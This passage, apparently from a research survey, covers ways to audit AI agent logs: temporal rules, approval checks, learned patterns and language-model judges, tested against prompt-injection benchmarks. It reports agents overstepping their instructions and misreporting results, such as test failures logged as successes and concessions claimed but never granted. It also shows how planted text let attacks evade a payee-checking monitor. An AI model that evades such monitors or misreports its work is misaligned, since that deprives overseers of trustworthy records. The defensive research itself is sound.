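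ONCE means "at some earlier time", the brackets give the window in hours, and o must be the same object in both places. In a test log, MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one 48 hours after it. MonPoly can also count events, for example to flag the third time an agent operates a device within six hours. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, notes that plain past-time temporal logic lacks the arithmetic needed for rules about rates.

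Kekatos and colleagues had to write these timed logs themselves because none of the three collections has timestamps. For the same reason, the five general rules accept any earlier approval in the same run, however old.

On STAC, MonPoly flagged the harmful final step in 347 of the 483 chains, or 71.8%. The researchers' own program and two other monitors, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number. An error in the temporal reasoning is therefore unlikely, but all the monitors relied on the same typed events, so their agreement doesn't rule out errors in how the events were typed.

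An early version of the script gave some calls the wrong type because it treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. Those letters also occur in "Slack", so whenever an agent invited someone to Slack, the script recorded an approval and none of the five rules could fire for the rest of the run. The error affected 595 calls. Fixing it and no longer counting read-only tools as approvals or risky actions raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

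The researchers also labelled 54 tool names by hand, and the script's main category matched in 47 cases. Using the hand-made labels for those tools raised detection to 79.9% but also raised the benign firing rate to 43.9%. The better labels identified more risky actions in both attacks and ordinary work.

### Approval rules in logs without approvals

None of the GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo contains an approval, so any payment in them violates the rule "no payment without an earlier approval". Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a plain list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts.

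The rules therefore do badly wherever risky actions are part of the job. In the simulated bank, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. In the travel agency, they flagged only 16.5% and 11.1%, respectively. The bank's detection rate overstates how well the rules detect attacks, because a run counts as detected if any rule fires anywhere in it, and the user's own task would probably have triggered a rule in many of the attacked runs.

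On R-Judge, the rules flagged 71 of the 301 unsafe records (23.6%) and 44 of the 270 safe ones (16.3%). Most of the unsafe records are unsafe because of what the text says, such as bad advice or leaked private information, which rules about types of action don't cover.

In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction and the agent then works alone, so the user has no chance to approve anything, and better logging alone wouldn't fill that gap. STAC has more conversation, but a strict search of the users' messages found permission in only 39 of the 483 chains, and it came before the harmful step in only 3 of those 39. Tool names aren't reliable evidence of permission either. One STAC attack passed the check because a call named "confirm_for_deletion" preceded the deletion, although the name doesn't show who confirmed it.

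For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs of tau-bench, in which agents serve airline and retail customers. Its policy requires agents to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking or an order. Users sent an average of 7.08 messages per run, compared with 1 in AgentDojo, so they had a chance to approve changes. In 1,039 runs (52.5%), the log contains explicit permission before the change.

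About 89% of the tau-bench runs contain a change, and in roughly four in ten of those the search found no earlier permission. Some agents may not have asked for permission, or some customers may have agreed in words that the search missed. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't measure a detection rate, because tau-bench has no labelled attacks. A dataset with conversations like tau-bench's and attack labels like AgentDojo's would be a much better test of approval rules.

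### Was the payee known before?

The recorded runs contain some history that a rule can use. Suppose a banking agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In a harmless run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history, while in an attacked run it goes to an account number that appears only in an email. The last call looks ordinary in both runs, so a rule can distinguish them only by using the earlier events.

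Kekatos and colleagues therefore tested a rule that flags a transfer only if the payee hasn't appeared earlier as the sender or recipient in account data. They wrote a similar rule for emails in the office suite.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bank: any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Bank: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
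| Office: any data sent out | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Office: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

In the bank runs, the narrower rule removes almost half of the false alarms and about 12% of the detections. The researchers also pooled harmless bank runs from all the models and found that 75 of 700 lost their flag and none gained one, which they report as highly significant. But the narrower rule can only remove flags, so no run could have gained one. Comparing the false alarms removed with the detections lost gives better evidence that the rule helps.

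The rule would still flag a first payment to a genuine new supplier. It would also pass the 450-euro payment in the purchase log if the seller was already a known payee, since it doesn't check amounts.

The rule also relies on a history that outsiders can partly write. Planted text can make an unknown payee look known, and adding one line got 94% of the flagged attacks past the rule in the bank and 99% in the office suite. Kekatos and colleagues changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name appeared in the answer to a lookup that the agent itself had made. None of the tested lines got past the changed rule, but an attacker who controls the service that answers the lookup could still defeat it.

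Both versions of the rule have the same detection rate and the same benign firing rate on the unaltered runs, so a test without an adversary would not have shown which version was safer.

### Rules written for a known task

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, obtained far fewer false alarms on AgentDojo. Their rule flags an action only if its target, such as an email address, came from a tool's output rather than the user and isn't legitimate for the task. Replayed on runs by 22 models, the rule reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%. It stopped about 71% of the successful attacks, almost the same share as the five general rules, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%.

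Much of the difference probably comes from the list of legitimate targets, which the researchers took from each task's reference solution. A company that audits real runs has no reference solutions, though a purchase order or a list of approved suppliers could partly replace them. Of the attacks that the rule missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task.

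On R-Judge, Xiao and colleagues' rules caught 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of the records they flagged were unsafe. The rules are based on R-Judge's own list of risk types, so they may fit this benchmark better than a company's logs.

### Twelve fields for a log

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every logged event. The right-hand column shows example values for the payment in the purchase log.

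| Field | Possible content for event 4 |
|---|---|
| timestamp | Day 1, with the time |
| actor | Buyer agent |
| tool | The payment service's tool |
| action | Payment |
| object | The order for 10 units |
| recipient | The seller's account |
| source | The quote that supplied the account number |
| approval_id | A reference to the user's approval in event 3 |
| session_id | An identifier for this purchase |
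| state_before | Account balance before the payment |
| state_after | Account balance after the payment |
| trust_domain | Whether the information came from the user, a trusted service or an outsider |

AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge record the tool and action, and sometimes the object or recipient, but not timestamps, approval references, session identifiers, account states or trust labels. The software that runs an agent has this information at each tool call, so recording it should take little extra work.

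The researchers also recommend tying each approval to the exact payee and amount, but the list has no separate amount field. Unless the designer adds one, the overpayment would appear only as a 450-euro difference between the two balances.

### When attacks are rare

Successful attacks far outnumber harmless runs in the GPT-4o collection, whereas a company's logs would normally have the opposite mix. If 1 run in 1,000 were an attack, 100,000 runs would include 100 attacks, and the five general rules would catch about 70 of them. The rules would also flag 29.3% of the 99,900 harmless runs, or about 29,300. About one flag in 420 would be an attack, and an auditor who took five minutes to check each flag would need more than 2,400 hours.

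Narrower rules do much better, although attacks remain a small minority of the flags:

| Rules | Attacks caught, out of 100 | Harmless runs flagged, out of 99,900 | Flags per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five general rules | 70 | 29,300 | 420 |
| Unknown payee, bank only | 70 | 24,000 | 340 |
| Xiao and colleagues on AgentDojo | 71 | 800 | 12 |
| Xiao and colleagues on R-Judge | 87 | 3,000 | 35 |

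A high share of correct flags can be misleading, as the last row shows. On R-Judge, where more than half of the records are unsafe, 97.0% of the flags were right. Based on the same figures, the rules flagged about 3% of the safe records. If only 1 run in 1,000 were unsafe, fewer than 3% of the flags would be right.

For half of all flags to be real attacks, a check that detects 70% of attacks could flag only about 0.07% of harmless runs. A set of 123 harmless runs is far too small to confirm a rate that low. Even if the check flagged none of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.4%. An auditor would need about 4,300 harmless runs without a single flag to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.07%.

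### Why the rates may not carry over

The rate at which rules fire on harmless runs depends heavily on what the agents do. A company whose agents mostly pay invoices should expect a rate closer to the bank's 79.2% than to the overall 29.3%. The rate also depends on the model. Across 22 models in AgentDojo, the general rules flagged between 16.7% and 34.8% of harmless runs and detected between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks.

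The harmless runs may also include attacker goals run as user requests. Before the researchers excluded one run without tool calls, the set had 124 runs, which equals AgentDojo's 97 user tasks plus its 27 attacker goals. The 25 runs in the bank and the 46 in the office suite match in the same way. AgentDojo runs attacker goals on their own as user requests to check that an agent can achieve them, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). If the set includes those runs, more than a fifth of the "harmless" runs are requests such as sending as much money as possible to a given account.

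The rate for ordinary tasks could then be well below 29.3%. But at most 27 of the 36 flagged runs could be of this kind, so the rules flagged at least 9 ordinary tasks, or about 9%. At that rate, 100,000 runs would still produce more than 9,000 false alarms.

Real work may also differ from the benchmark in length and content. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful and the agent should follow them. Longer runs give a rule more chances to fire on legitimate actions, and helpful outside instructions make the origin of a request a weaker sign of attack. The AgentDojo attackers also weren't trying to evade these rules, and Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is very easy to build a defence that stops one fixed set of attacks.

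### Scoring whether an agent followed a procedure

An auditor may also want to know whether an agent followed its instructions when nobody was attacking it. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a rule language for this. Rules can refer to tool calls, their arguments and their results, combine them with temporal operators, and range over values found in the trace. For example, a rule can require the agent to eventually write back every file it reads. The program lists the files in the trace and tests the rule for each one.

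Every rule has a weight, and the trace receives a score between 0 and 1:

compliance = 1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

To test models, Elkoussy and Perez wrote 12 templates for procedures with loops, branches and lists of items. The tools perform simple arithmetic and have names like "tool_a", so the names don't reveal the procedure. A program runs each procedure correctly once and derives the rules from that reference run, which has 2 to 50 tool calls. Seven models each completed 360 runs. The table shows the weight of each type of rule and the range of pass rates across the models.

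| What the rules check | Weight | Lowest and highest pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent took the right branch | 2 | 65.2–100% |
| Arguments match the prompt | 1.5 | 74.1–100% |
| The whole sequence is in order | 4 | 11.1–68.6% |
| Particular pairs of calls are in order | 3 | 14.4–80.5% |
| The number of calls is right | 3 | 86.4–98.3% |
| All arguments are exact, including computed ones | 1 | 68.1–99.6% |

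Every model did worst on the layer that checks the order of the whole sequence, but failures there didn't always lead to wrong answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15.3% of these checks but gave the correct final answer in 94.4% of runs. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.874 against 0.735) but answered correctly in only 43.3% of runs.

Some of the ordering violations were probably harmless. The tools have no side effects, and models sometimes sent calls together when the procedure listed them one after another. If neither call needs the other's result, this can't change the answer. *MANTRA* (2026), which describes another way to generate compliance tests, notes that an agent may have several valid ways to complete a task. Its checks enforce order between calls that depend on each other.

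A reference run alone doesn't show which calls must happen in a particular order. In *TraceCompiler*, El Yadouni and Li (2026) examined 3,350 travel-planning dialogues with known dependencies and found that only 58.4% of pairs of consecutive tool calls were real dependencies. When they accepted a dependency only if the later call used a value they could trace to the earlier one, 92.8% were real. A similar test could help rule writers drop unnecessary ordering rules. But it would miss that approval must come before payment if the payment call uses nothing from the approval.

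Auditors also need to choose the weights carefully. Suppose an auditor scored the purchase log on four rules, with weights in parentheses: the whole sequence is in order (4), approval precedes payment (3), there is exactly one payment (3), and the amount is right (1). The overpayment breaks only the last rule and scores 1 − 1/11, or 0.91. A payment of the right amount just before approval breaks the first two and scores 1 − 7/11, or 0.36. Elkoussy and Perez chose a low weight for exact arguments so that one arithmetic error wouldn't lower a score too much, but a user who has lost 50 euros might weigh the two faults differently.

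### Did the answer come from the tools?

Elkoussy and Perez also used their language to test whether an agent's answer rests on evidence in its trace. The rule requires every file path, identifier and number in the final answer to appear in some tool's output. They asked three models, which could list directories and read files, to locate functions and classes in 16 public collections of Python code. This produced 1,917 usable traces.

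For every model and prompt, at most 4.1% of answers were both correct and supported in this sense. Under the default prompt, the two larger models answered about half of the questions correctly, but almost none of those answers satisfied the rule. These models did worse on less popular code, which suggests they were relying on memory from training, although popular code may also differ in size and complexity.

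More answers passed under a stricter prompt that required the models to answer only from evidence or refuse. For the larger models, however, most of the additional passes were refusals, which satisfy the rule automatically because they name no file or function.

The researchers compared the rule with a language-model judge that read each trace. The rule marked 20.9% of answers as supported, and the judge marked 6.4%. The two agreed on 77.6% of traces, only slightly more than the 75% or so expected by chance at those rates. The rule tests only whether a name occurs in the tool output, so it can pass an answer that mentions the right file but says something false about it.

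### Learning the usual pattern

All of these checks need someone to write rules or a reference procedure. An alternative is to learn from past traces what agents usually do, then look for departures from that behavior.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds such patterns from 12 public datasets, covering work such as programming, web browsing and customer service. Each pattern has one state for each activity plus a starting state, and its transitions record which activity directly follows which. The program that builds the patterns drops any transition that occurs only once in the data, unless that is the only way to continue. The patterns have just 7 to 43 states.

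These patterns fit new traces from the same datasets almost perfectly. On the eight datasets of real runs with outcome labels, the average replay fitness, here the share of steps that the pattern allows, was at least 0.997. The patterns also rejected at least 99.9% of real traces after the researchers shuffled the steps, so they weren't loose enough to allow any sequence.

Replay fitness did not predict which runs would fail. Its AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen failed run as worse than a randomly chosen successful one, was about 0.50, no better than chance. Failed runs mostly consisted of the same transitions as successful ones. A classifier trained on richer features, such as how often a run visited each state and how many errors occurred there, reached an AUROC of 0.941 on the dataset where it performed best, but it needed labels showing which past runs had failed.

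Cho and colleagues also built a monitor that tries to spot failing programming runs before they end. It scored 0.904 on F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of flags that are right. Because 84.3% of the runs in that dataset fail, a monitor that flagged every run would have scored 0.914.

A pattern of this kind also can't represent most approval rules, because its state depends only on the latest activity. Suppose many past traces were "quote, approve, check stock, pay" and many others were "quote, check stock", with no purchase. The learned pattern allows a stock check after a quote and a payment after a stock check. It therefore accepts "quote, check stock, pay", which has no approval, even though every past payment was approved.

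### Rare but valid routes

An agent can depart from the usual pattern without making a mistake. El Yadouni and Li learned a workflow for requesting money through a payment app from three recorded runs. Two runs found the recipient in the app's friend list, and the third used the phone's contacts. When the researchers withheld the third run and learned from the other two, the workflow couldn't find the recipient and stopped to ask for help. Using the phone's contacts was valid, but neither training run had done it. That route would have worked for all three requests, but the traces couldn't show this because a trace records only the route the agent took.

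Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth (2025), in *COMPASS*, studied an agent that answers questions about a database of semiconductor suppliers. The agent can search for an entry, read its description and run a query. The researchers asked 69 questions ten times each, which gave 690 traces, and used process mining to compare runs that the agent itself had classed as successes and failures. The agent sometimes queried straight after a search without reading a description, a shortcut that was neither clearly wrong nor clearly right. It did this in 14% of unsuccessful runs and 9% of successful ones.

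A new prompt that restricted the order of actions cut the shortcut's overall frequency from 10% to 5%. Scores rose for questions that involved one, two or three links in the database (from 0.16 to 0.26 for three). They fell from 0.20 to 0.16 for the hardest questions, which had four links, and Dorsch and colleagues attribute this drop to the more rigid procedure. An auditor who treated every early query as a violation would have flagged many runs that the agent considered successful.

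Collecting more traces helps, but slowly. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, calculate that it takes more than 298 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a route that occurs in 1% of runs. For a route that occurs in 1 run in 1,000, the same calculation gives about 3,000 runs. Cho and colleagues' program would need about 4,700, because it normally drops transitions seen only once. Even then, the traces would show only that agents sometimes take this route, and agents can sometimes take an attack route too.

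### Common violations

Fournier and colleagues built a small calculator from three agents and ran it 290 times on the same sum. The manager agent was instructed to delegate all calculations and never call a tool itself, but in most runs it called the arithmetic tools. A pattern learned from these traces would classify the manager's tool calls as normal and might classify proper delegation as an exception.

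The traces also contained an uncommon call to a tool for evaluating parentheses. The sum had no parentheses, but the model sometimes added them. This call broke no explicit instruction, whereas the manager's frequent calls clearly did.

In a larger example, Xiao and colleagues checked runs from the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, against 37 rules from its written policies. Among Claude 3.7's runs that achieved the right outcome, between 97% and 99% broke the rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) used an AI-powered tool to check 424 runs from the same benchmark and also found violations that outcome-only scores missed.

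Cho and colleagues learned a pattern from four models' runs on tau2-bench. When they replayed the runs against this pattern, every model had a perfect fitness of 1.000. Nearly every run could still have broken a policy, because they learned the pattern from the agents' behaviour and not from the policy.

Learned patterns can still help an auditor decide where to look. Fournier and colleagues used theirs to find points where runs diverged, then asked a language model whether the agents' written instructions explained the difference. At one point, the calculator agent did the addition in some runs and the manager did it in others. The language model found an instruction about the order of operations that explained why addition came next. That instruction didn't specify which agent should do the addition, but the manager's own instructions did. Even after the researchers gave the manager an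 explicitly empty list of tools, it still made some calls. The calls stopped only when the researchers also reworded the task and the manager's role.

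## Experiments: language models as readers of agent logs

Fixed rules and learned patterns both depend on classifying events by type, which is hard when agents make promises, refuse requests and report results in prose. Researchers have tried giving this job to language models. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the models did fairly well when given a stated requirement to check. They did much worse at finding the step where a long run went wrong.

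### When a sentence is a promise

Suppose the seller agent writes "I'll try to ship by Friday" and the parcel leaves on Monday. The seller's message has at least three reasonable readings, and each leads to a different verdict.

| Reading | What the seller owes | Verdict on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| A promise to ship | A parcel on its way by Friday | Broken |
| A promise to make an effort | A real attempt by Friday | Undecided, unless the log shows what the seller did |
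| A forecast | Nothing | Nothing to check |

The surrounding messages may make one reading more likely. If the buyer agent had asked "Can you guarantee Friday?", the seller's "I'll try" is close to a no. If the buyer agent replied "Good, then I'll cancel my other supplier" and the seller didn't object, "I'll try" is closer to a promise. Someone has to choose a reading before a formal rule about deadlines can apply. The parties can make this choice easier by agreeing on conventions beforehand, such as that a hedged statement never creates a commitment.

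A tentative statement can also start to look like a commitment as agents pass it on. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated company where a finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18% discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. A later summary left out that limitation, the customer database listed the request as reviewed, and the email to the customer presented the discount as approved. A model that read only the email would extract a valid offer.

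### From text to verdict

A procedure for checking free text could have five steps, shown here on the purchase log:

1. **Split the log.** Software groups the entries by purchase and numbers every message and tool call.
2. **Extract events and promises.** A language model reads each message in context and fills in a fixed form. For event 2, it enters the seller agent as debtor, the buyer agent as creditor, payment of at least 400 euros as the condition, and shipping within 3 days as the promise. It also copies the words it relied on.
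3. **Apply the rules.** A program compares 450 with 400 and looks for a carrier record dated no later than day 4.
4. **Cite the evidence.** Each finding lists event numbers and quotations, and a program confirms that the quoted words occur there.
5. **Refer doubtful cases.** A person decides what the model could not settle.

The last step need not include every ambiguous sentence. The software can apply the rules under each plausible reading and refer a case only if the readings lead to different verdicts. For example, if the parcel had left on Thursday, the verdict would be the same under every plausible reading of "I'll try".

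Models can also help human annotators. In *Annotrace* (2026), a tool for labelling runs step by step, a model drafts answers to the same questions that the annotators will see. In one example that shows why the steps matter, the agents answered the user's question correctly, but the run contains eight wasted search cycles and a verification that the agent's own reasoning contradicts.

### Naming a failure and finding it

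Two collections from 2025 set the starting point. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted failures into 14 types. Their taxonomy, MAST, comes with 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks. To measure how well annotators agreed on the types, they used kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

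A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Human experts reached 0.88 with one another, and a language model reached 0.77. The rule and the judge that Elkoussy and Perez compared on code-search answers reached only about 0.09.

Agreement is not always as high as MAST's. *BenchTrace* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash label failures in six kinds of task. Even when both models marked roughly the same steps as a core failure, their kappa for the type of failure ranged from 0.23 to 0.64.

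Rare failure types also take many traces to find. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a longer list, with 26 detailed types drawn from 3,211 failed runs. Samples of 50 runs revealed all the broad categories but only 81% of the detailed types, and finding 99% took 2,000 runs. The rarest types include misread tool output, which an auditor of payments would want to know about.

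In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), models had the harder task of finding the errors in a trace and naming the type of each. Four experts marked 841 errors in 148 traces of agents that researched questions or repaired software, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each trace. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 54.6% for locating errors in the research traces but only 18.3% for getting both location and type right. On the software traces, it scored 23.8% for location and 5.0% for both.

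Trace length was part of the difficulty. The software traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read, and three of the eight models couldn't process them. Scores also fell as traces got longer. Nearly every model scored zero on errors where an agent lost track of earlier information or instructions. Forgetting the user's 400-euro limit would be such an error for a buyer agent. Only four of the 148 traces contained no error, so TRAIL provides almost no evidence of how often a judge flags harmless runs.

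Newer models still locate errors poorly. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. On software engineering runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5 found the exact location in 17.9% and 19.1% of cases, and the proprietary models did about as poorly. These scores come from a different test than TRAIL, so they don't show how much models have improved since then.

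The same models did better when they only had to decide whether a run contained an error. Their F1 was about 88% on runs in which an agent operated a computer through text commands and about 70% on software engineering runs of similar length. They are therefore more useful to an auditor for choosing which runs to read than for explaining what happened in them.

### Which agent, and at which step

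When several agents worked on a failed task, an auditor may want to know which one caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define this as the agent that made the earliest decisive error. A single action is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one, and adjusting the later steps to follow from it, would make the run succeed.

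The Who&When collection has 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, or almost half an hour per failure, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of them. The best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases. The best score for identifying the right step was 14.2%, and it dropped to 8.77% on the one hand-designed system in the collection.

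This is difficult partly because nobody can rerun a finished log with one action changed, so the experts had to imagine the result. Who&When Pro, a successor described in *ReCast* (2026), avoids this problem. Its makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. *BLADE* (2026) tests attribution methods partly on this collection, after removing data that would reveal where the errors are.

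In natural failures, several agents can make mistakes that depend on one another. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore uses expert labels that allow for more than one defensible attribution. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a score that counts any step within a fixed distance of the labelled one as correct. This precision may be enough for an auditor who reads the neighbouring steps anyway.

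Causing a failure is also different from breaking a rule. If the purchase counts as failed because the goods never arrived, the overpayment is still the clearest violation in the log, but it isn't a decisive error, since paying 400 euros wouldn't have made the goods arrive. Conversely, in the Minecraft trials described earlier, agents caused failures by faithfully carrying out the wrong assignment. An auditor who asks only who caused the failure will therefore miss violations that didn't affect the result.

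### The right result by a forbidden process

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used *CXBENCH*, a benchmark of 120 simulated customer-service tasks, to measure how often that happens. The tasks cover banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, where regulations often prescribe what an agent must tell a customer. For example, if a US bank requires a customer to confirm an orally reported error in writing, it must say so when the customer reports the error and give the address. An agent can file the dispute correctly and still omit this information.

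The researchers extracted 55 obligations from regulatory texts and merged them into 53 "rule cards". Each card links a cited provision to the behaviour it requires and to the evidence a log should contain. Three components then check each run:

| Component | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome checker | The final business records | The dispute concerns the right transaction |
| Fixed rules | Order, permissions and matching fields | The submitted form matches the one the customer confirmed |
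| Language-model judge | The meaning of messages | The agent gave the required notice and made no misleading promise |

A run passes on process only if it satisfies every applicable fixed rule and every item on the judge's checklist. Seven models attempted each task once, giving 840 runs. The outcome was right in 582 of them (69.3%), but only 116 (13.8%) also passed on process, so four out of five runs with the right outcome failed at least one process requirement. The gap was widest in banking, where 94.3% of runs had the right outcome and 5.7% passed both checks.

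Fixed rules alone would have missed most of these cases. Of the 466 runs with a right outcome and a faulty process, 329 were flagged only by the judge, 38 only by the rules and 99 by both. In one insurance run, the two methods found different faults. The customer confirmed a corrected form, and the software submitted exactly that form. The rules flagged that the agent had never checked whether the person reporting the claim had the authority to do so. The judge flagged that the agent had given the required notices for the first version of the form but hadn't properly carried them over to the corrected one.

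Not all of these failures are breaches of law, because some requirements come from company procedure and any failed checklist item, however minor, fails the run. The choice of rules can also change a score greatly. When Yu and colleagues let gpt-5.4 submit forms itself, its pass rate on both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Most of that drop came from rules and checklist items about how the agent submitted the form, including a ban on submitting it directly. With those rules and items excluded, the rate was 18.3%.

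To test the judge, an expert reviewed 120 runs by gpt-5.4-mini. The judge caught 83 of the 93 runs that the expert failed, a detection rate of 89.2%, and flagged 4 of the 27 that the expert passed, a benign firing rate of 14.8%. It failed slightly fewer runs than the expert did, so an overly strict judge doesn't explain the high failure rate, at least for this agent. But the researchers had used the same 120 runs to refine the judge, so it may do worse on new ones. Because the expert passed only 27 runs, the true benign firing rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 32%.

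### An auditor that has to cite its evidence

CXBench gives its judge a checklist, but the auditor agent in EAIR has to work out what went wrong from a run's messages, tool calls and results, and the company's policies. It looks for cases where agents each act reasonably but together break a company-wide requirement. In one of the five simulated workflows, several service agents compensated the same customer. Each stayed within its own limit, but their combined payments exceeded a shared cap in 47 of 60 runs.

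For every finding, the auditor must identify where the agents interacted, how the fault developed and which requirement failed, and cite the steps that show this. A program checks that each cited step exists and contains the quoted words. A separate assessment then evaluates whether the cited steps support the finding. If they suggest a problem but don't establish a violation, the finding remains a lead.

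Ma and colleagues tested the auditor, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 runs. The fault the workflow was designed to provoke occurred in 44 of them, and the auditor reported a problem in all 44. A blind review by another model, GPT-5 mini, confirmed that at least one finding in each of these 44 runs described the right fault.

The evidence requirements made findings easier to check but did not improve detection. When the researchers gave the same model a short free-text prompt instead, it also reported a risk in all 44 runs. But a program could trace every citation for only 42 of its 87 findings, compared with 80 of 81 under the full requirements. Traceability is still a modest standard, because the quoted message may be false, as the seller's "shipped" may be. Such quotations fit what Wang and colleagues call a "candidate" link, which marks content that may have contributed to a claim without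 establishing that it supports it.

The auditor also reported problems in 33 of the 56 runs without the target fault. Some of these reports may be correct, since a run can contain other faults. In one case, an agent that had no tool for changing accounts wrote that it had granted concessions, including a price guarantee. Other agents told the customer that these were in place, although a lookup had just returned no records. This is the same kind of fault as the unsupported "shipped". GPT-5 mini judged all 37 findings in these runs to be supported, but the experiment can't provide a benign firing rate because it has no set of runs that people have confirmed to be clean.

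Results also depended on the model behind the auditor. With the same instructions, DeepSeek V4 Pro reported a problem in all 44 runs with the target fault, Kimi K2.6 in 41 and Grok 4.20 in only 18. Grok did poorly because it often declared a run clean before the output of its own inspection commands had arrived, as the logs of its audits show.

Finally, Ma and colleagues ran the auditor on 100 traces from MAST, chosen without looking at the labels. It reported one finding on each of 29 traces and none on the other 71. Every citation pointed to a real step and quotation. All seven findings on HyperAgent, a software-repair system, concerned the status of checks or other actions, such as a failed or unfinished test recorded as a success.

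This run shows that the method can handle logs from other systems, but not how accurate the auditor was, because the researchers didn't compare its findings with any labels. The 71 traces without a finding may contain faults the auditor missed. Comparing the findings with MAST's labels would have helped only partly, since a language model also produced those labels.

### How judges compare with fixed rules

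**Repeatability.** A fixed rule always gives the same verdict on the same typed events, but a judge's verdict can change with the model. Yu and colleagues regraded 720 runs with gpt-6-astra in place of gpt-5.6-sol. The process verdict stayed the same in 92.2% of runs. The overall pass rate rose only from 13.9% to 14.7%, but the pass rate of one agent, glm-5.1, rose from 21.7% to 28.3%. These figures probably understate how often the two judges disagreed, because a run that broke a fixed rule failed whatever either judge concluded. *MAESTRO* (2026) also found that judges with identical inputs and definitions can disagree about the cause of a failure.

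Auditing one run in EAIR took an average of about 304,000 input tokens and seven minutes. That is faster than the half hour a person might need, but 100,000 runs would require 30 billion tokens. A map of which agents exchanged messages reduced the input by 22%, and the auditor still found all 44 target faults. Rule-based checking takes far less computation. Bollig's monitor for code reviews, for example, needed less than a tenth of a millisecond per event.

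**Long logs.** Judges can become less reliable as runs get longer, which also distorts statistics based on their verdicts. If an auditor knows a judge's error rates, a standard correction estimates how many runs really contain a violation. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies the defects that judges miss in commercial transaction agents, calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

actual rate = (share of runs flagged − benign firing rate) / (detection rate − benign firing rate)

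Suppose a judge detects 80% of violations, flags 5% of harmless runs and flags 20% of an agent's runs. The estimated violation rate is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 20%. If the agent's runs are unusually long and the judge detects only 40% of violations in them, the correct figure is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.40 − 0.05), or 43%.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge's error rates are the same for every agent. It cites an analysis of three judges that read the runs of web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Correcting one agent's success rate with a judge's error rates on the other agents left it up to 10 percentage points too high or 19 points too low.

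**Omissions.** A program can easily establish that a complete log has no carrier record. A judge has to detect the omission, which it can't do without the relevant steps. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. These rates don't show detection, because the judge's input was identical without the faults and it flagged the same runs just as often.

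Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the clean versions of the runs from the rate on the faulty versions. For these four fault types, the difference was zero. When he told the same model to check each step, it flagged all the faults and none of 100 clean runs. The support desk followed a script and each faulty run had a single planted fault, so results on real logs may be worse. Still, the judge failed earlier because of what it had been shown and asked to do, and an auditor can easily change both.

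A judge that sees every step can still miss an error in one of them. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists "argument blindness", a failure to detect that an agent passed a wrong value to a tool, as a risk for judges that compare runs. The 450-euro payment is an error of this kind, and a program that compares two numbers will always catch it.

Fixed rules have the opposite weakness, since they miss familiar content when it is reworded. In another EAIR workflow, a judge found that agents had disclosed restricted information in 70 of 90 runs. A search for the exact restricted values found 32 of these, and a list of typical phrases found 64 without flagging any of the other 20 runs. The phrase list did badly on financial forecasts, where it found 3 disclosures and the judge found 18, because agents reworded the figures. Both methods were measured against the judge's verdicts, so the comparison can't show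 where the judge was wrong.

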